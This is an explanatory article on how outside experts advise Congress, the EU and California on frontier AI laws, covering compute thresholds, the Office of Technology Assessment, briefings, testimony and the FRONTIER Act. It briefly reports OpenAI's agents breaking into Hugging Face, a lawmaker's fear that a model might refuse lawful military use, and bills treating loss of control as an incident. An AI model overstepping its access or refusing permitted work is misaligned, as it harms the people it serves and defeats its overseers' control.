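# How AI safety experts advise legislators on frontier AI rules

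## Why do legislators need outside experts on frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2024 and 2026, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules for the companies that train these models, other American states took up similar bills, and members of the US Congress drafted a federal law. Most of the legislators involved have no training in the technology, so they turn to advisers from outside the legislature, paid or unpaid, for technical or policy expertise.

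### What frontier laws require

Statutes often define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under the EU's AI Act, the heaviest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, start at 10²⁶ and add a revenue test of $500 million a year for the developer (called a "provider" in EU law). The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models qualify. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen between the two thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals by the Washington think tank CSIS.

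CSIS found four duties in all nine. Developers must write a safety framework explaining how they will handle severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. They must also publish the framework (often with redactions), assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce them. Most of the nine also require incident reports. California normally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Lawmakers agree less on outside audits. Those in California and New York included an audit duty in their bills but removed it before the final text. Illinois legislators kept theirs, which Babwah Brennen (2026) describes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* as a yearly third-party audit.

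A legislature votes on a statute, and later codes and guidelines spell out what a company must do in practice to comply. The AI Act, for instance, sets broad duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models may cause. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep it secure. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), published on 10 July 2025, which developers may sign to show compliance. For incident reports, the Code sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms. The AI Office, the European Commission department that organised the Code, also enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Filling in detail can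 amount to making new law. The Act leaves evaluation by outsiders optional, whereas the Code requires it with some exceptions, and companies complained that this went beyond the statute.

Small technical choices in a bill's wording can decide which models the law covers. An early version of RAISE had a separate tier for distilled models, which are small models trained on the output of larger ones. CSIS thinks New York's legislators were reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caused alarm in January 2025. But distillation is only one way to make a small model powerful, and the rule could have missed a model made by another technique. The final text drops the term. A legislator without technical help would have had little chance of spotting the problem.

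### What advisers do

Advice to a legislature covers five jobs, and someone who is good at one of them may be poor at the next.

- Explaining the technology. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, for example, runs a yearly boot camp for congressional staff.
- Assessing a risk, which may mean testing a model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five developers to examine their models before release.
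- Judging a proposal: which companies a threshold would catch, or whether anyone could carry out the audit that a bill demands.
- Drafting or correcting text. Thirteen independent experts, the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, drafted the Code. The developer Anthropic published a framework of its own in 2025 and recommended it to legislators.
- Testifying, which means giving a statement at a public hearing that stays on the record. A briefing is a looser thing, an informal session for lawmakers or their staff, usually without an oath or a transcript.

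Academics, researchers at non-profit organisations, company staff and government institutes all advise legislators, and some people are involved in several places. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio backed California's S.B. 1047, a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. CSIS attributes the similarity between American and European rules partly to this overlap. If so, the agreement between the texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because several legislatures may have heard much the same advice from much the same people.

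The people who know the most about frontier models often work for the companies with the most at stake in the rules. Congress faced this problem long before AI. In 1963, Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied for expert advice on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it.

### How large the knowledge gap is

State legislators have more AI bills to consider each year. MultiState, a government-relations firm, counted fewer than 200 in 2023 in its tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Its *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 634 bills in 2024, of which 99 became law, and 1,208 in 2025, of which 144 became law. By June 2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.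 Totals depend on how an AI bill is defined. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, from Engine, a group that represents start-ups, puts the 2026 session's total at more than 1,500 bills in 45 states.

Very few of these bills concern frontier models. Babwah Brennen counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by 1 July 2026, many of them on matters such as companion chatbots and health insurers' use of AI, and found only Illinois about to add a full frontier law. The totals therefore reflect how often legislators deal with AI of any kind. Frontier rules are a burden more because each text is long and difficult. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, nearly 270 pages long, to collect comments from experts and the public, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.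 *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The draft has since been split up, and a separate FRONTIER Act now holds the duties on risk plans, incident reports and outside verification.

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that some legislative staff come to him saying only "my boss wants to do something on AI." Whoever answers such an open request helps set the agenda, well before there is a draft to correct.

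Congress also has fewer people to take in advice than it once did. The number of committee staff fell by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015, and the number of hearings fell by 63 percent between the Congresses of 1979–80 and 2015–16. These figures come from a 2019 National Academy of Public Administration study that Congress ordered, and are cited in the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Personal offices spend more of their fixed budgets on answering constituents. In 2019, Harvard's Belfer Center called Congress one of the most advised bodies in the world and said the core problem was the gap between the information Congress receives and what it can absorb. On that view, more reports would help little unless offices also had someone able to understand them.

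### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress employed its own experts for more than two decades. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in October 1972, when most federal science advisers reported to the President. In the House debate, Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies".

A study by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, who could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. OTA's governing board could also start a study, as could the director after consulting the board. The board, which approved the committees' requests, had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, plus the director as a non-voting member. OTA's staff then worked out the scope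 with contractors and outside panels, gathered evidence and expert opinion, wrote the analysis and put it through peer review. The full report went to the requesting committee, and every member of Congress could have a summary. OTA laid out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one, so members who distrusted each other's aims could in principle work from the same report.

In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal year 1974 to about $22 million a year when it closed. For most of its last decade the law capped its staff at 143, and it hired contractors for specialist knowledge. In a 1990 survey of congressional staff, half the respondents called OTA very useful and none called it "not useful", according to The New Republic's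 *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad*, which argues for reviving the office. According to the same article, lawmakers at a hearing after the anthrax letters of 2001 cited a 1993 OTA report on weapons of mass destruction, although the office had been closed for six years.

Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, during a Republican drive for smaller government under Speaker Newt Gingrich. The main criticism was that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, chair of the responsible subcommittee, granted that OTA had done a good job but argued that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, as it was then called, could do the same work. Critics had also complained for years that OTA's studies came too late. A full report could take 18 months or more, and members had sometimes voted by the time it appeared.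 There was a political complaint too. OTA had doubted that President Reagan's missile defence plan would work, and Senator Jesse Helms accused it of being obsessed with proving the plan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, later answered that the technology plainly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so. This history matters for AI advice because OTA's board was split evenly between the parties, yet that did not protect the office once its technical finding contradicted one party's policy.

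Representative Henry Hyde supported a compromise that would have moved a smaller Office of Technology Assessment, with $15 million a year, into the Congressional Research Service. The compromise never became law, but Congress also never repealed the 1972 act that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no money, staff or board.

### What the successor team replaces

Part of OTA's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO published its first technology assessment in 2002 and set up a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, in 2019. The team started with 49 staff and expected to have 175 in 2025, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). By then it had published 32 assessments, including two on generative AI in 2024. The team also gives quick advice, which OTA's critics had wanted.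 In 2024 it gave more than 90 consultations, some within 24 hours, in which staff reviewed draft bills, analysed data or helped members prepare for hearings.

GAO's team, then, has at least as many staff as OTA had. Its shortcomings are mostly institutional. No bipartisan board of legislators governs it, and it sits inside an agency whose habits come from auditing. The American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that GAO's assessments offered few policy options. That criticism is dated, since a 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine set out eleven. GAO believes it has substantially closed the gaps in science advice identified in the 2019 study. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, was less positive, telling Transformer that the team was "better than nothing".

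The team's position is also less secure than its growth suggests. It has no statute of its own, and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposes to give it one and make it permanent. GAO, its parent agency, planned for 3,210 full-time posts in its budget request for fiscal year 2027, 10.2 percent fewer than at the end of fiscal year 2024.

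### Whether to rebuild

On 29 October 2026, four Democrats and one Republican, Obernolte, introduced a House bill to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. Most of its changes address the complaints made in 1995. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office*, any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval and would get a reply within 14 days. The board would try to balance its formal studies between requests from the two parties and would publish the director's yearly count. The office would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid duplication, and could take on outside scientists and engineers for up to a year.

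Supporters want an adviser with no stake in the outcome. Kosar says legislators lack a broker who can "help legislators understand what they're not being told", a role that neither companies nor privately funded fellowships fill well. He expects such an office to attract people who know much more than the average legislator, but not people from the cutting edge of AI. That may be enough to explain the technology or judge a bill. Assessing the risk of a particular model is harder, because the 1972 act, which the new bill would amend, bars the office from running laboratories or test facilities. The office would still depend on developers, government institutes or other outside laboratories for new test results.

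Cost is the more obvious obstacle. The bill doesn't specify an amount, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent request. OTA's last budget would be worth about $45 million today. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, who has argued for revival since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million. He also thinks it would need a new form because committees have less power than they did in the 1990s. With $6 million, the office could answer questions but could hardly produce the range of full assessments that OTA did.

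Others doubt that the political support would last. The 2019 study did not evaluate a revival, and Michael McCord, a panel member, pointed out to Congress that it had consistently chosen for 25 years not to bring OTA back. The panel preferred a small office under a congressional science adviser, who would help committees hire experts and use the advice they already receive. The biotechnology commission included a version of that idea in a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. This approach fits the Belfer Center's diagnosis better than a new body that writes reports would.

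Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, which Transformer credits with one of the first parliamentary studies of generative AI, six months after the launch of ChatGPT. A full OTA report could take three times as long, so such offices need not be slow. The example is less informative about whether they influence frontier rules, because the office advises the German parliament, while the law that binds frontier developers in Germany came from the European Union.

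## How does expert advice reach a bill in the US Congress?

Congress no longer has its own technology office, so advice on frontier AI usually enters through the office of a single member. From there it must pass through several rounds of drafting, a committee and votes in both chambers. Outside advisers can follow the first stage fairly well but often lose track of the later ones.

### From a request to a draft

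A member who wants to do something on AI usually gives the job to a legislative assistant who also covers other subjects. The assistant reads what the Congressional Research Service has published and calls think tanks, companies, academics and advocacy groups. Some staff have had AI training, but it may not have covered frontier models. Stanford HAI (2026) spent one morning of its August 2026 congressional boot camp on health care and robotics. A staffer could learn a lot about AI there and still need help with a computing threshold.

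The adviser's job at this point is to explain the problem and set out some options. Often only the assistant hears this advice, and it can be lost when the assistant changes jobs or the member decides that the subject belongs to another committee. Staff also want political information, because most offices prefer to back bills that might pass. An adviser who knows only the technology can give them about half of the information they need. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules, recalls that staff often asked what some other group thought of its proposals.

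Once the member has chosen an approach, advisers may offer model legislation or edit the office's text line by line, and lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel put the result into statutory form. This process can be slow. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a two-page framework on extreme AI risks in April 2024 but did not turn it into a bill until December.

Offices then circulate the draft, sometimes only to people they trust, and an expert without a copy can do little to correct it. In September 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were revising a safety bill that Klobuchar and Thune had introduced in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Gold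 (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that people following the bill thought it was the only one with a chance before 2027.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act and invited comments. But comments to Congress leave less of a public record than comments to a federal agency. An agency making a rule generally has to keep a public file of the comments and answer the significant ones. A congressional office doesn't have to do either, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so an expert who sends corrections may never learn whether anyone read them.

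### From introduction to a vote

After introduction, a bill goes to one or more committees. Advisers can then help by endorsing it publicly. The Center for AI Policy says it is the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill to spend $5 million on customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA. It thinks such a short list suggests to members of Congress that experts do not take the risk seriously. Endorsements seldom matter, though, if the committee's chair has other priorities. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down their advanced systems. It was still in committee in mid-September.

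A committee chair who wants to advance a bill may hold a hearing and then a markup, where members debate and vote on amendments. Advisers supply wording for amendments and tell staff what a rival amendment would do, sometimes within hours. If two offices agree on a change on the morning of a markup, outside experts may not learn of it until after the vote.

Party leaders decide most of what happens next, and advice to a bill's authors does not help much if the House speaker will not schedule a vote. WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson opposed rushing AI legislation in September 2026 and argued that companies should police safety themselves.

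A senator can try to pass a bill without the usual wait by asking for unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this with his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September 2026. The bill would require a kill switch in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This was partly a question about definitions, which experts could help to settle in committee, but a request for unanimous consent leaves no time for them to do so.

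The other way to avoid the queue is to add a provision to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, chiefly the National Defense Authorization Act and the spending bills. Advisers need to keep these provisions short, because long ones are easy to drop. The Center for AI Policy submitted fifteen proposals for the 2026 defence and spending bills, and says several offices invited it to do so. In November 2026, members circulated revised language from four bills on chip exports for inclusion in the next defence act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions. A small group of leaders and committee heads settles the final text, largely in private, and can cut an adviser's provision at the end.

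### Private meetings

The fullest description of private meetings on AI safety comes from the Center for AI Policy, which wrote it in spring 2025 while appealing for donations. The organisation expected to close within 30 days without them, so it had good reason to present its work favourably, and its account should be read with some caution.

The Center began in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience, and averaged about six full-time staff. In under two years it held 406 meetings with congressional offices. It tried to meet most of the staffers responsible for AI policy in both chambers for 30 minutes each, about once a quarter. It found that many of them had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe, or had never heard the argument made calmly. At that pace a staffer spends about two hours a year with the Center, which is enough for an introduction and some follow-up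 questions but hardly enough to work through a long bill.

The Center also ran expert panels on subjects that congressional staff already cared about, such as AI and music or AI and education. The speakers had different views and good credentials, but the Center's main aim was to meet staff who did not yet know it. In February 2025, fourteen university teams came to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training, walked around the exhibits for half an hour.

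The Center recalls "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with congressional staff. Offices were more receptive to mandatory audits. They invited the Center back to meet more senior people, and some asked it to comment on bills. The Center therefore built its model law around private audits, with a small government office able to block an AI model whose audit was inadequate. In April 2025 it revised the model law to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans.

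Advisers who want to keep meeting with congressional offices have a reason to leave out proposals that would end the meetings. The Center acknowledged that an enforceable global moratorium would probably protect people better than audits, but it saw no way to bring one about. Its staff were probably right about Congress in 2025. But offices that heard only proposals they were willing to consider could easily have concluded that safety experts thought audits were enough. What Congress would consider also changed quickly, and by September 2026 a senator and a representative were preparing a bill to ban superintelligence.

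The Center claims that three offices accepted its edits to AI bills, such as edits to strengthen a safety office or keep its officials financially independent. None of the three bills passed. The Center will not name the offices because that would break Washington's conventions on confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Its public endorsements are easier to verify. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices behind them quoted it in press releases, but this is weak evidence that the Center changed a bill.

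### Closed briefings

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, used a closed briefing to reach colleagues directly. On 9 September 2026, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported his letter inviting all senators to a one-hour session a week later. It named three speakers:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern neural networks;
- Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI;
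- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

The developers were absent from the briefing. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this with the Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023, where senators asked technology executives what rules they could accept. The article describes the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules are written. This understates Tegmark's stake, because his institute had a policy to promote. The day before the briefing, the institute held a rally-like assembly in Washington, where Sanders told nearly 300 people that he would introduce a permanent ban on superintelligence the following week.

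Hinton spoke to both senators and representatives on 16 September. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays NBC News, reports that Kennedy was the only Republican senator there. It mentions other safety experts without naming them, so the evidence that Tegmark and Cotra took part is the previous week's announcement. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu* quotes Ted Lieu on the subject but does not say whether he attended.

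No one took minutes or gave evidence under oath. The public knows about the session only from what participants told reporters afterwards, and much of the coverage relies on a single NBC report. Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that "we need to slow down", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He also thought Congress had perhaps a year to act. None of this shows what he recommended in the session, what the senators asked, or whether anyone disagreed with him. HuffPost Greece's retelling also wrongly attributes Kennedy's kill-switch bill to Hinton.

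The briefing probably didn't prompt either of the two bills that came up around the same time. Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill on the day of the briefing, so the text must already have existed. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill for a ban on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but they had announced the plan on 3 September, so the experts could at most have affected its details. The briefing may have mattered more for senators who had no bill yet, but nobody has said publicly what those senators took from it.

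Sanders had tried a public version in April. He brought Tegmark and the Montreal researcher David Krueger to the Capitol for a livestreamed panel of about 75 minutes, and two Chinese experts joined online. All four agreed that Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity was not overstated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. The closed session, by contrast, included a Republican who had a bill of his own.

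Members can also find it easier to admit their worries in private. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) describes concerns that three members raised at a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026. One worried that federal workers were giving sensitive data to chatbots, another asked whether AI-made pornography using a real person's likeness should be illegal, and a third feared that a model might refuse to let US forces use lethal force. These concerns are largely unrelated, and an expert on frontier models could properly address perhaps one of them.

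### Testimony

A hearing leaves much better evidence of what an expert advised. The witness submits a written statement beforehand, summarises it aloud, usually in five minutes, and then takes questions from members, who have about five minutes each. Members can later send written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee normally publishes the answers with the transcript. For technical advice, the written parts are often the most useful because a witness can define terms, cite evidence and propose wording that would be hard to follow if read aloud.

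The chair's party chooses most of the witnesses. A House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing in September 2025 on pre-emption, which means overriding state law with federal law. The Republicans, who held the majority, called Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and David Bray of the Stimson Center. All three favoured pre-emption, according to Akin's *AI Hearings* (2025). Thierer gave members a choice between a general moratorium on state AI rules and narrower measures, one of which would pre-empt only the regulation of frontier models. His advice helped members who already wanted pre-emption decide how much of it to write into law.

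The subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, called the hearing "perhaps the last" before a markup. By that stage an office has often chosen its general approach, and a witness who wants a different one has to persuade members in public whose positions are already known. Testimony works better for pointing out a fault in a proposal or putting a warning on record. Critics can later quote testimony and hold the witness to it, which they cannot do with advice given in a private meeting.

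Congress also holds too many hearings for any one to get much attention. Its committees held four on AI in that week alone. Members come and go during hearings, and the same few staff who take the private meetings do much of the reading.

### Fellows inside the office

A fellowship lets an expert work inside Congress. TechCongress recruits people with technical careers, such as engineers and security researchers, and places them with members or committees, usually for about a year. Selection is competitive, and successful applicants interview with congressional offices before agreeing on a placement. An orientation covers how Congress works, since most fellows start out knowing far more about software than about legislative procedures such as markups.

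The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a similar programme for specialists in AI, biotechnology and other emerging technologies. It trains its fellows in policy work before they start and helps match them with hosts, including congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship for conservatives interested in AI policy. It mainly teaches people who already work in or near government, so they can use what they learn in their existing jobs.

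Fellows placed in congressional offices do ordinary staff work, such as meeting lobbyists, writing questions for hearings, comparing versions of a bill and explaining to the member what an amendment would do. They can therefore notice a technical mistake the day it enters a bill, whereas an outside expert may not see the text for weeks. They also learn which compromises the office has already rejected, while outsiders can only guess.

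The office gains a specialist whom it usually does not have to pay, but only for a limited time. Work on a bill often takes longer than a one-year placement, and when the fellow leaves, the office may again have no one who can judge the advice it receives. A fellow also works for the member. If the member drops an audit requirement, a fellow who disagrees may still have to help write the bill without it, and the public will probably never learn of the disagreement.

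### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan's bill shows how far an outsider can trace advice when both the discussion draft and the introduced bill are public. On 23 July 2026, about seven weeks after releasing the draft, they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, with four more members from both parties. Several important provisions changed between the two versions.

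| Subject | Discussion draft (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Exempted companies with little revenue, whatever they trained | Covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws overridden | State rules on developing models in general | State rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
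| Power to suspend a model | No equivalent | Commerce secretary may act against an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Protection across the whole industry | No protection |
| Other subjects | Workforce, cybersecurity, and research and development | Left out |

The new coverage rule closes an obvious gap in the draft, which would have let a well-funded company with nothing to sell train a frontier model without any obligations to the government. The bill requires every frontier developer to meet transparency and incident-reporting rules. Heavier duties, such as a yearly independent audit, depend on revenue and spending on AI development. About five companies would reach the top tier, where they must also hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously. The spending test counts costs however a company enters them in its accounts, which seems intended to prevent evasion.

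At least one commentator publicly criticised the draft's exemption, but the criticism appeared within days of the bill's introduction, when the authors must have finished most of the revision. Other people may have made the same point privately in June, or the authors' own staff may have noticed the problem. The two texts are consistent with all of these explanations.

The shorter reporting deadline has at least two other possible sources. New York's RAISE Act already used 72 hours, so the drafters could have copied it. News of the Hugging Face break-in, which came out shortly before the bill's introduction, also made a 15-day wait look very long. The bill counts some events as incidents before they have harmed anyone, including the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and a developer's loss of control over a model. Researchers have long worried about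 both, but the bill's text doesn't show which researcher, if any, persuaded the drafters to include them.

The suspension power could have come from any of several sources. The commerce secretary could restrict a model's development, release or use inside the company provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding of danger. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill-switch bill on the same day. The Center for AI Policy had also proposed emergency powers, along with mandatory audits, in its model law. That resemblance is not enough for a lobbyist to claim success, because when several groups recommend similar things to the same offices, it does not show which of them Congress listened to.

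Advice can also get lost when a bill is cut down. The draft's whistleblower section covered the whole industry, and employees could not sign away their rights. The FRONTIER Act lets any member of the public report an incident in confidence but does not protect employees who do so from being fired. The drafters may have dropped the section for a procedural reason, to keep the bill away from additional committees, since the full draft could have gone to as many as eight. The bill also gives the new under secretary who would run the system no budget and no power to demand documents when an incident report leaves something out.

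To show that a particular expert caused a change, one would need the expert's comment, its date, and the bill's text from before and after the office received it. Ideally a staffer would also confirm the connection. For the FRONTIER Act, the public has the two versions and a few published reactions. They show that the bill's authors made substantial changes during the comment period, several of them in directions that safety experts favour. It is unknown how much the comments contributed to these changes.

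### The incoming Congress

The November 2026 election changed who will receive this advice. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and they will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Every bill that has not passed expires when the new Congress meets in January, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, a Republican who has not agreed to her changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Hinton had warned about recursive self-improvement in September, but many others had also warned about it.

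Democrats have not settled where such a bill should go. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI, a temporary panel devoted to that subject. Lau and colleagues cite a November Semafor report that some Democrats due to lead committees opposed the idea because it would take work from their own panels. Senator Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

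A select committee would appeal to advisers because its staff could specialise, and an expert could explain a threshold once rather than in eight committee offices. Its value to them would depend largely on whether it could write bills. If it could only hold hearings and publish reports, the standing committees would still control the text, and advisers would have to brief one more office. In September, Kennedy rejected Paul's proposal for a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence because he thought another study would cause more delay. The existing committees can also reasonably argue that their staff already know the laws on banking, defence or consumer protection that an AI bill would have to fit.

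House members have set up an informal group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members and chairs from both parties. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, using their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. The caucus cannot send a bill to the floor, but it could give experts a known place to call during an incident. Relying on members' existing contacts will, however, favour experts they already know.

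Democrats need Republican votes even with large majorities. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In September, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax." If he vetoes frontier rules, Democrats will need votes to override him from Republicans such as Obernolte, who has so far not joined Trahan's new draft.

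## How have American states used experts to write frontier AI laws?

State legislatures usually move faster than Congress, and California's passed frontier AI bills in both 2024 and 2025. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both, but experts played different roles in each. Advocacy groups backed the first, S.B. 1047, and prominent researchers argued over it in public until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then commissioned a report from academics, and Wiener drew on it for the second, S.B. 53. When Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, California became the first state with a statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

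### Sponsors in California

In most of the United States, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. Californians call that legislator the author, and use "sponsor" for an outside organisation that formally backs the bill and often helps write it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), an entry in a national bill tracker, follows the general usage and lists two Democratic legislators as sponsors. The California Legislature's Senate analysis names three organisations under the heading "Source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

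A sponsor typically brings the bill's author an idea and sometimes a full draft. It then recruits supporters, finds witnesses for hearings, answers questions from committee staff and advises the author on which amendments to accept. Its experts can therefore follow the wording from the first draft to the final vote, which advisers to Congress can seldom do. California's committee analyses also list a bill's sponsors, although they don't show who wrote which clause. The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, would not name the congressional offices that took its edits. Because a sponsor wants its bill to pass, legislators can't treat its advice as neutral.

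S.B. 1047's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research organisation. Two of the three also sponsored S.B. 53 in 2025, so academics did not replace advocates between the two bills. For the second bill, the advocates had an official report to cite.

### The dispute over S.B. 1047

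Bennett (2025), in *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)*, summarised the earlier bill for legislators. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down completely, and reasonable measures against critical harm. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. An independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and updated the rules on coverage. If a model caused death or serious damage, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

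Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio publicly supported the bill. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, so a legislator could not have resolved their disagreement by comparing their credentials.

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, another opponent, feared that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with their models. She also thought the shutdown rule would discourage programmers from building on openly released models, because the original developer might have to switch them off. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the general technology. Supporters replied that the bill covered only a few very expensive models, and that the possible harms were serious enough to justify precautions.

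Only part of this dispute was about AI. How likely a model is to help someone build a weapon is a question for AI researchers and biologists, but whether a developer should pay for a stranger's misuse is a question of liability law, and the effect on open software is largely a question of economics. The researchers who signed letters and articles gave legislators their views on all three without saying where they were experts and where they were informed citizens.

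In his veto message, Newsom partly agreed with both sides. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. But he thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any solution should be based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

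### The governor's working group

In September 2024 Newsom asked three people to lead a study: Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, Berkeley's dean of computing. They formed the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill and would now help lead the search for an alternative.

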